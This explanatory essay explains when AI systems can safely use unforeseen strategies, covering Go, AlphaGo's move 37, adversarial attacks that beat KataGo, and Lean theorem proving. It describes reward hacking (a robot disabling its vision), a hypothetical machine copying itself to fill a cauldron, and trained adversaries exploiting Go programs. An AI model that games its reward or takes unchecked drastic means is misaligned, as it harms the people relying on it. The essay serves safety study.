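# Closed domains such as Go and theorem proving, where an AI can safely use strategies no one foresaw

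## Six conditions that make novel strategies harmless

A closed domain is a setting in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system can use any strategy it finds without doing harm. The usual examples are the board game Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and formal theorem proving, where a small computer program accepts or rejects every step of a mathematical proof. AI systems have succeeded in both by taking steps that experts would not have chosen, such as the thirty-seventh move of the second game that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Actions in an open-world task, by contrast, affect things that no written list of rules or goals covers. For example, a doctor who tries a new treatment may injure the patient in a way that nobody thought to forbid.

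Designers who worry about strange strategies can limit both the outcome a system produces and the steps it takes to get there. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on a website about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), covers both. In its example, a system that has seen five good burritos should make a sixth that closely resembles them, because the designers cannot list every poison that a looser definition of "burrito" would allow. Limiting the steps is called conservative planning. The system should buy ingredients at a shop and cook them, as people do, even if it could build microscopic machinery to assemble the burrito.

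Conservative planning is a backup for other safeguards. If another safeguard has a loophole, a plan that exploits it will probably include a step that no person has taken before. A system that avoids such steps, or flags them for a person to check, is less likely to carry out the plan. Conservative planning can still fail, because familiar methods can also do harm. In one of Arbital's examples, a system that is only allowed to produce smiles in familiar ways might hand out heroin.

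Arbital also describes a system in a video game whose goal is to move a box to the end of a room. The human players it has watched all run along the ground, but the system can fly. A conservative plan keeps to the ground, but this restriction seems unnecessary, because the box arrives either way and flying disturbs nothing that anyone cares about. What has to be true of a setting before a designer can safely drop the restriction?

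### Why strong optimisation finds strange solutions

Every task of this kind has a success test, the rule or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A side effect is a change that the chosen method causes but the success test does not count. Strong optimisation produces side effects systematically.

Edge instantiation is the tendency of strong optimisation to pick extreme solutions that lack features people took for granted. The article *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with a machine that has to fill a cauldron. Its designers had about four buckets of water in mind, but if the score rises with the amount of water, four thousand buckets beat four, and the machine floods the workplace. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helpers to carry the water. If they instead award 1 point for four buckets or more and 0 for anything less, extra water earns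 nothing. The machine can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, and so its expected score, by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron.

The cauldron is a thought experiment, and the article offers edge instantiation as a hypothesis about very capable systems. The hypothesis draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximising some variables tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves one version of this. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the optimiser's score depends on only some of them. The score is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute it includes. If the optimisation converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there, because otherwise the optimiser could raise the score by shifting resources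 away from that attribute. A second theorem shows that if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, the optimisation leaves people worse off overall.

The theorem also implies that a designer can accept a system driving the omitted attributes to their minimum if nobody loses anything as a result. A Go program may play graceless moves and a theorem prover may write an unreadable proof, but neither matters if people only wanted a win or a valid proof.

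In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe the same difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of objective. Consequentialist objectives score an outcome regardless of how it came about, while deontological objectives score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Developers want consequentialist objectives because they can reward results nobody yet knows how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer. But Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed consequentialist objective brings about catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour in the same environment would be safe. To avoid this without limiting the agent's abilities, the designer would have to supply a prohibitively large amount of information about what people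 want. Go requires little such information, because its scoring rules fit on a page and cover everything that matters within the game.

### Logical games and rich domains

Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes chess as mathematics from chess as something two people do in a room. In the room, a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the board while the opponent isn't looking. In logical chess, the board and the two players are the whole universe, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. A logical game is any game treated this way, as if nothing else existed. Strictly speaking, only imagined games qualify, because every physical thing interacts with every other, so in practice a designer has to ask how close a real system comes.

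Alignment researchers contrast such games with rich domains, which have too many strategies for us to survey and no known rules that firmly limit what can happen. Go has too many lines of play to survey, but no sequence of legal moves can do anything except add stones to the board and remove them. Logical Go is therefore not rich, and Yudkowsky classes logical chess the same way. Real-world chess is rich, since nobody can list all the ways to affect an opponent.

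This distinction explains how someone can trust a strategy they could not have predicted. A spectator who cannot guess a Go program's next move still knows that the worst it can do is lose the game.

### Two senses of "closed"

People use "closed" in two senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean that everything that matters in a domain is listed, or that actions inside the domain change nothing outside it.

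Logicians have studied the first sense for decades. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) considered what to conclude from a missing entry. If an airline's records show no Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. This step is invalid in ordinary logic, because a missing entry leaves the matter unknown. The clerk is using what Reiter called the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that cannot be proved true as false.

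Reiter stressed that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain". It can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database includes the fact that at least one of two statements is true, but not which one. Neither can be proved on its own, so both count as false under the rule, which contradicts the database. Reiter showed that Horn databases, which have a restricted form, never produce this kind of contradiction.

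A reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, similarly treats anything missing from its list as having no value. This is safer when someone can confirm that the list is complete. An airline knows all its flights because it schedules them, and the inventors of a game know its rules because they wrote them, but nobody has listed everything worth protecting in an office.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a version of this problem. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, set out a theory of choice under uncertainty, first published in 1954. Taken to its logical extreme, the theory requires a person to choose a single plan for their whole life in view of everything that might happen, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". In practice, people reason about small worlds, which are descriptions that leave out most distinctions. "The brown egg is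 rotten" completely describes a world containing one egg, but it covers 2,048 states of a world that also contains the other eleven eggs in the dozen.

A small world can mislead by leaving out events that change what a prize is worth. In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between three apparently sure things: a sedan, a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and the money is worth more if someone in the family falls ill. By Savage's test, a small world is good enough roughly when the difference in worth between any two prizes is the same whatever happens in that world. A lottery passes because the winning number affects an ordinary person's life only through the prize. Savage could find no general way to apply the test without knowing a good deal about the larger world, and called the difficulty "ground for caution".

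*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) presents an objection to Savage's view that spelling out more considerations cannot change which act is best, since a rational person has already taken them into account implicitly. The objection is that spelling them out changes the best act all the time, so people should expect to enlarge their models as they go. This objection seems hard to answer for machines. A person who leaves a vase out of a plan still knows about vases, but a reward function with no entry for the vase does not take it into account even implicitly.

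A closed domain needs only a complete account of what can happen. The rules of chess give one, even though nobody can work through everything that follows from them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, thinks a game is a small world "almost by definition", which is compatible with Savage's view that it is beyond human power to plan even a game of chess completely.

The second sense of "closed" concerns cause and effect, and a domain can be closed in one sense and open in the other. A warehouse robot's actions have real effects, but if its score includes a price for every object it might damage, the score leaves out nothing that matters. A computer simulation of a bridge is sealed off from the world, so a simulated collapse hurts no one. But if the score ignores rust, the winning design may still be a bad one.

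### The six conditions

For the choice of means to be harmless, a domain has to be closed in both senses, and people also have to be able to use its results and bear its failures. A closed domain meets six conditions:

1. People know the rules completely.
2. The success test measures what people want.
3. Whatever enforces the rules does so without fault.
4. Actions affect nothing outside the domain.
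5. Results do no harm when someone takes them out of the domain.
6. Failed attempts cost nothing, and the system can repeat them.

A domain can involve chance and still have fully known rules. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that decision theorists speak of risk when all the possible states and consequences are known, of ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown but knowable, and of uncertainty when the problem itself is ill-defined. A game with dice involves only risk, so it can be closed, but uncertainty violates the first condition. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) imagine a game of chess in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop. They argue that the real world changes in this way, and they repeat a warning from economics that imposing closed models on open systems can be catastrophic.

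The second condition fails when a system can score well without doing what the designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls this reward hacking and gives the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. The test would be flawed even if the robot obeyed every rule.

Knowing all the written rules of a game does not guarantee that the program running it enforces them correctly. The program may contain a bug, which then acts as an extra rule that nobody wrote. A strong optimiser searching for points will use the bug like any other rule.

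The fourth condition applies the second sense of "closed" to everything the system does while it works. The fifth applies after the work is finished. People can forget a game of Go when it ends, but they ask for proofs, designs and computer code because they want to use them, so these eventually leave the domain.

The sixth condition is that the domain must be safe while the system is still learning, as well as after training. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making behaviour that scores well more likely, so the system fails many times before it succeeds. Amodei and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but that putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet is a very bad idea.

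### The argument in symbols

A short calculation shows why these conditions make a limit on means unnecessary. Let s be the state of the domain, such as the position on a Go board, and let e be the state of everything else. When the system takes an action a, these change to s′ and e′. The first assumption is that neither the domain nor the action influences the rest of the world:

P(e′ | s, e, a) = P(e′ | e) for every action a.

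In other words, someone who knows the present state of the outside world and wants to predict its next state learns nothing from hearing what the system did. The second assumption is that the total value of things, judged at some fixed later date, is a sum of two parts:

value = g(final s) + h(e).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Take any two policies, A and B, that start from the same situation. After one step, the probabilities of the various outside states are the same under A as under B, because the action does not enter into them. The same reasoning applies to the second step and to every later one. The average of h(e) is therefore the same number under both policies, and it cancels when one subtracts:

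value of A − value of B = (average of g under A) − (average of g under B).

The right-hand side does not include the steps that A and B take, so two policies that reach equally good final states are equally good, however odd one of them looks. Limiting the means can therefore only shrink the set of available policies, which makes the result worse unless the best policy is a familiar one.

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves a more general result of this kind. If actions do not influence the outside state, any policy that is best for the inner problem is also best for the whole, even when rewards arrive at every step and the inner problem's reward depends on the outside state. The aim was faster learning. In the paper's example, a system tunes a mobile phone network and assumes that its actions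 do not affect the number and location of customers. The assumption might fail even there, since customers may leave a network that serves them badly.

They also describe how to find the outside variables from data, by looking for variables whose next values have almost no statistical dependence on the system's actions once their present values are known. This has a serious gap as a safety check, because the data only cover actions somebody has already tried, and a novel strategy may consist of untried ones.

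Each piece of the calculation can fail. If people have the rules wrong, or a bug breaks them, the domain can reach states that g was never meant to evaluate. If the success test differs from g, the system will maximise the test, and the equation gives no assurance about the result. Because g looks only at the final state, it leaves out anything lost along the way, though including a clock in s can account for something simple such as time. The equation compares finished policies, so failures during training have to be considered separately. The assumption of a sum can also fail, for example when a proof is worth less because someone else has already published one. The means still don't matter in that case, but a test confined to the domain cannot measure the full worth of the result.

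The equation for e′ fails if actions affect anything outside the domain. It also fails once someone reads the result, because the outside world then depends on s. A mathematician may act on a proof, and a firm may build a design, so two results with the same g can have quite different effects. The argument therefore covers the system's work only until someone reads the result, and what people do with the result afterwards needs a separate check.

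### The box and the vase

Amodei and colleagues illustrate side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its way. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step. The short route takes 3 steps but breaks the vase, which is worth 5 points to its owner, a loss the reward doesn't count. The long route goes around the vase and takes 5 steps.

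| Route | Steps | Robot's reward | Damage to the vase | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Long | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 | 5 |

The robot scores the short route at 7 and the other route at 5, so it takes the short one. The true values are 2 and 5, so the owner ends up 3 points worse off than with a robot that couldn't find the short route. The vase's value doesn't affect the choice, so the robot would break a vase worth 5,000 points to gain 2. This is what Amodei and colleagues mean when they warn of major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

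Here, s contains the box's position and the number of steps so far, and e contains the vase. The vase breaks on one route and survives on the other, so e′ depends on the action and the fourth condition fails. A designer could count the vase as part of s. The action would then affect nothing outside s, but the second condition would fail because the success test omits something people want, an intact vase.

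Subtracting 5 points for a broken vase would fix this case, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and the designer cannot list everything. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for AI agents, treats avoiding such unlisted damage as an implicit safety constraint that people expect an agent to respect. The designer could instead set a general penalty for disturbing things, but would have to choose its size. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the agent should avoid breaking a vase on its way across a room but still break eggs when the task requires it. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 2 points sends the robot around the vase, but if the short route were the only one, a penalty of more than 7 would stop it from delivering the box at all.

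If the same room is in a video game where the vase matters to no one, the damage is 0. The true values are then 7 for the short route and 5 for the route around the vase, so the short route is the right choice. The robot's reward and behaviour are the same as before. A designer who made it walk around the vase because people do would give up 2 points without preventing any harm.

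## Go: why any legal move could be allowed

Go meets all six conditions, so DeepMind could let AlphaGo play any legal move. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. In the version AlphaGo played, each player then counts their own stones plus the empty points that only they surround. White, who moves second, gets a few extra points, including a half point that rules out draws. The superko rule prevents endless loops by forbidding any move that repeats an earlier whole-board position.

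These rules are complete, which satisfies the first condition. The scoring rule measures what people want as long as they want a win. The software lets the program choose only among legal moves, and anyone who doubts the software can replay the game in another program. AlphaGo only output a point on the board, and Aja Huang of DeepMind placed the stone there by hand. A finished game leaves a record that people can study or ignore, and a lost game wastes only computing time.

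### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves. The number of possible games therefore has about 360 digits, so no computer can check every game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples.

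The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time. The team then trained a copy by reinforcement learning, in games against its own earlier versions. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end of the game. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

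The value network estimates how likely a player is to win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program had played against itself.

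A tree search combined the two networks by simulating possible continuations, thousands of times per move. At each step of a simulation, it followed the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One was the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The other was a bonus proportional to

P ÷ (1 + N),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When a simulation reached a new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, rough playout to the end of the game. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often.

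The bonus steers the search towards moves that people would play, but only at first. Suppose the policy network gives a familiar move a probability of 0.4 and a strange one 0.0001. After 3,999 tries, the familiar move's bonus has shrunk to 0.4 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0001, the same as the strange move's bonus before its first try. From then on, the familiar move needs better results to stay ahead.

Silver and colleagues used the original policy network in the search because it worked better there than the stronger copy. They suggest this is because human players consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore had an estimate of how likely a person was to play each move. It used these estimates only to decide which moves to explore first, but a designer who wanted conservative planning could have used them to forbid any move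 with a probability below, say, 1 in 1,000.

### Move 37

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 a stronger version played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul. AlphaGo won the first game and played Black in the second, on 10 March.

AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players normally do this on the fourth line from the edge or lower. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which seems to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a person playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, in an account published by Google Arts & Culture, says this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations and that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". A ban on moves that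 a person had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing would have excluded it.

DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis recalls in an anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help win the game. Kierulf (2016) explains the move more specifically in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*. AlphaGo had already made an odd play at move 15, much earlier than professionals would and without the usual preparation. It added another stone at move 29, and the shoulder hit made the earlier stones work together. AlphaGo got about 10 points of territory in an area where its play had looked premature.

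A single win does not show that a particular move was good, since AlphaGo might have won without it. KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, provides better evidence. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's analysis plays one exchange of moves and then the same shoulder hit. KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaGo's successors, so it may share some of AlphaGo's errors, but the move's fame would not have affected its analysis.

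### Playing to win by half a point

Even after move 37, professionals could not tell who was ahead. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), Hassabis said the commentators kept changing their minds while AlphaGo's estimate of its chances rose through the second half of the game. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading.

The reward helps explain this, because any win earns +1, whether by half a point or by 50, and any loss earns −1. Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning, usually by 20 points, and another gives a 95% chance, usually by half a point. The first has an average reward of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the second 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A program trained on this reward prefers the second move, although a spectator who counts territory would think it weaker. If several moves all lead to a certain win, they earn the same reward,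 so the program can give away points without lowering its reward.

People often build up a visible lead because it protects them against their own later mistakes. A program that judges positions more accurately needs less protection. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, described the program's play as edge instantiation. Strong players had always produced a visible lead in territory, so people took it for part of winning. The reward was not based on having such a lead, so a strong enough optimiser stopped building one.

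Giving up the visible lead harmed nobody, unlike flooding the workplace in the cauldron example. The reward would be a poor measure of success for someone who wanted the program to teach good endgame play, because a student needs to know which moves lose points needlessly.

Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that AlphaGo had deliberately hidden its strength until it was too late for Lee to respond. The program had trained against itself and probably had no model of human players, so the positions looked even only because of how people judge Go.

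Yudkowsky also argued that AlphaGo's moves were hard to understand even after people had seen them. An eleventh-century engineer who saw a diagram of an air conditioner would not know why it cooled a house, because the explanation depends on laws about pressure and heat that no one had discovered yet. Go has no undiscovered laws, so its surprises are smaller. Professionals missed the value of move 37 only because they could not work out its consequences.

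### Game 4 and the moves that really were bad

Yudkowsky wrote this commentary after the second game and published it during the third, which AlphaGo also won. Lee won the fourth on 13 March. AlphaGo had built a large framework in the centre of the board, and Lee broke into it with move 78. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79. When it fell behind, it played several strange moves that lost more points, then resigned after Lee played move 180. Michael Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match, called move 78 "really brilliant" in the American Go E-Journal (2016).

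Google put the chance of a human playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. Hassabis said AlphaGo had assigned an extremely low probability to Lee playing there. AlphaGo's search used the policy network to predict the opponent's moves as well as to guide its own, so it probably spent few simulations on move 78 and had no good reply ready. The low probability may have kept AlphaGo from searching Lee's move deeply enough in game 4, although in game 2 it had searched deeply enough to choose move 37 despite a similarly low probability.

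Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" the commentary. He had mocked the idea that human professionals could spot AlphaGo's mistakes, and AlphaGo then made mistakes that they could spot. He called the program "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its strange moves were too clever for people to follow but a few were bad. The games might even have looked close because of a quirk in the search method. The explanation based on the reward still holds, because it follows from how DeepMind trained the program, but it does not show how much of AlphaGo's strange play was good.

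Nobody could have reliably told a strong move like AlphaGo's move 37 from a mistake like its move 79 before it was played. AlphaGo's team could still safely allow both and find out afterwards which was the mistake, because a bad move could lose only one game. A hospital that received two equally strange treatment plans would have to find out which was the mistake before it used either.

### Millions of free defeats

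AlphaGo started from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, losing as many as it won. A person playing four games a day would need more than 3,300 years to play that many.

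AlphaGo Zero used a single network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning. In each position, a tree search looked ahead and usually found better moves than the network had proposed. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three hours, the program played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. At ten hours, it favoured a weak corner move. After 36 hours, it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none.

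A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games. It then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a similarly designed program that had learned from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred variations that nobody had known. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, cites move 37 as evidence that learning from rewards can produce new knowledge, because such learning reinforces whatever works, even without a human precedent. The program found such moves without needing human approval, and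 human players have since studied them.

This method depended on failure being harmless. A program that begins with random moves will make almost every kind of mistake. The first three days of training included 4.9 million defeats, so if even one in a thousand had injured someone, 4,900 people would have been injured.

### Programs that beat KataGo by playing badly

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a weak player could still exploit weaknesses in a Go program after so many games. The researchers trained adversaries, programs meant only to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest Go program available to the public.

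Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but it had no access to its internal settings. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won more often.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, a version roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo used computer rules that count every stone still on the board, so the scattered stones cancelled KataGo's territory. Human players usually agree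 to remove hopeless stones before counting, and most would probably have called the same board a win for KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers trained a second adversary, which found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

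Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary lost to amateurs but beat KataGo, which beat professionals. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

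KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where this attack was under way. The adversary then won as few as 0 of 50 games. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different ring.

### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) expected a reliable defence to be easy to build in Go. The programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and even a novice can learn to avoid the ring attack. The researchers tested three defences.

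The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had continued since Wang's experiments. The second ran for nine rounds, each training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, the team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

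| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
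| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but the superko rule forbids the recapture. KataGo gives them away even though its network receives information about which moves superko forbids. The gift would not help KataGo even without the rule.

All three defences made attacks require more computation or work less well, and extra search helped in several cases. The new adversary's win rate against the nine-round defender fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. But Tseng and colleagues could still train an adversary to beat each defended program while it searched enough to play at a top-human or superhuman level, often using a small fraction of the defender's training computation. Training against a known attack worked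 well against that attack, but not against variants that people can hardly tell apart. The older network design was probably not the cause, since the transformer also lost. The team still suspects training by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters weaknesses it can't already exploit.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found a similar problem in programs of the same family trained on two much smaller games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces from a chocolate bar with one poisoned square. Both games are small enough that a computer can work out the correct move in every position and compare it with the program's choice. The programs played strongly overall but kept missing rare moves that perfect play required. Training them with more of the known correct answers brought them substantially closer to perfect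 play, but this isn't possible for full-sized Go because nobody has solved it.

### Cheap errors are not rare errors

Odd moves do no harm in a closed domain, but they may still lose the game. KataGo can satisfy every condition and still lose nearly all its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

The expected harm from a kind of error is its probability multiplied by the harm it does. In a closed domain an error does no harm, so the expected harm is zero even when errors are common. The adversaries benefited from this as much as KataGo did, because they could lose any number of games while searching for a weakness.

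Unlike in Go, an error in an open-world task can cause harm, and a record of wins in Go is little evidence of how likely such an error is. Players had used KataGo for years before anyone published the ring attack, and nothing in its ordinary results suggested that a weak opponent could beat it 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures could be disastrous in automated trading or self-driving cars. A trading program with a comparable weakness would lose money to the first rival who found it.

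## Theorem proving: checking the statement and the proof

Formal theorem proving turns mathematics into something like Go, with a fixed set of legal moves and a program that rejects all others. The program is a proof assistant, in which people or AI systems write mathematics as code. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

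In Lean, a statement works like a specification, and a proof is an expression that meets it. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a proof of A followed by a proof of B, stored as a pair. Swapping the two halves gives a proof of "B and A". If someone forgets to swap them, the first half proves A where the specification requires B, and Lean rejects the pair. Longer proofs combine many moves of this kind, such as applying a general theorem to a particular case or replacing a term with its definition. A small program called the kernel checks that each move is legal.

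Most people don't write these expressions by hand. They write short commands called tactics, which search for a suitable expression, and Lean's front end translates the result and passes it to the kernel. As long as the kernel works correctly, no mistake in the front end can get a false theorem accepted. An AI system that writes proofs can likewise guess, copy or add thousands of unnecessary lines, because the kernel checks only the finished expression.

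This is why people can trust a proof that none of them can follow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take five months.

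The rules of Lean are public and complete. They are a version of type theory, a foundation for mathematics that Bertrand Russell proposed after finding a paradox in set theory. Hales cites a 1997 result in which B. Werner translates ordinary set theory into this kind of type theory, and a version of the type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions. A mathematician who accepts those assumptions therefore has little reason to distrust the rules. It is harder to establish that a given statement matches what people want and that the computer enforced the rules.

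Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, his version is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because writing a statement down does not assert it. An AI system that tried to prove it would fail.

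Allowing zero by mistake can also make a theorem trivial to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a competition problem about an endless word that repeats itself, in which N is the length of the shortest repeating block. To express "shortest", the Lean version assumed that shifting the word by any number of letters smaller than N changes it. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so the assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the theorem in a few lines that had nothing to do with words. The fix was to consider only shifts greater than 0.

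Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five problem collections that researchers use to test AI provers, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them the software could certify a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of contradictory assumptions. Several of the collections are copies of one another, so these figures do not give an error rate. Many other warnings come from Lean's convention of giving every calculation an answer. In the natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 and division by zero both give 0. A person who forgets this when translating a textbook problem may change its meaning.

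Experts can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, spread through more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks Axiom's proof of the statement is the best evidence that the statement is right.

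This evidence works well against the mistake in the Fermat example, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. It works less well against the mistake in the word problem, where the error made the proof possible. Someone still has to read the definitions or test them on known cases.

Sometimes the code omits the theorem readers care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of these, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the formalisations were unfinished.

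A reader also has to keep a theorem's conditions in mind. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and it included a Lean proof. A theorem about a fluid with no such force would need its own statement and proof.

### Compiling 13 million lines

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to protect the rest of his machine, and tried to compile it, but the computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

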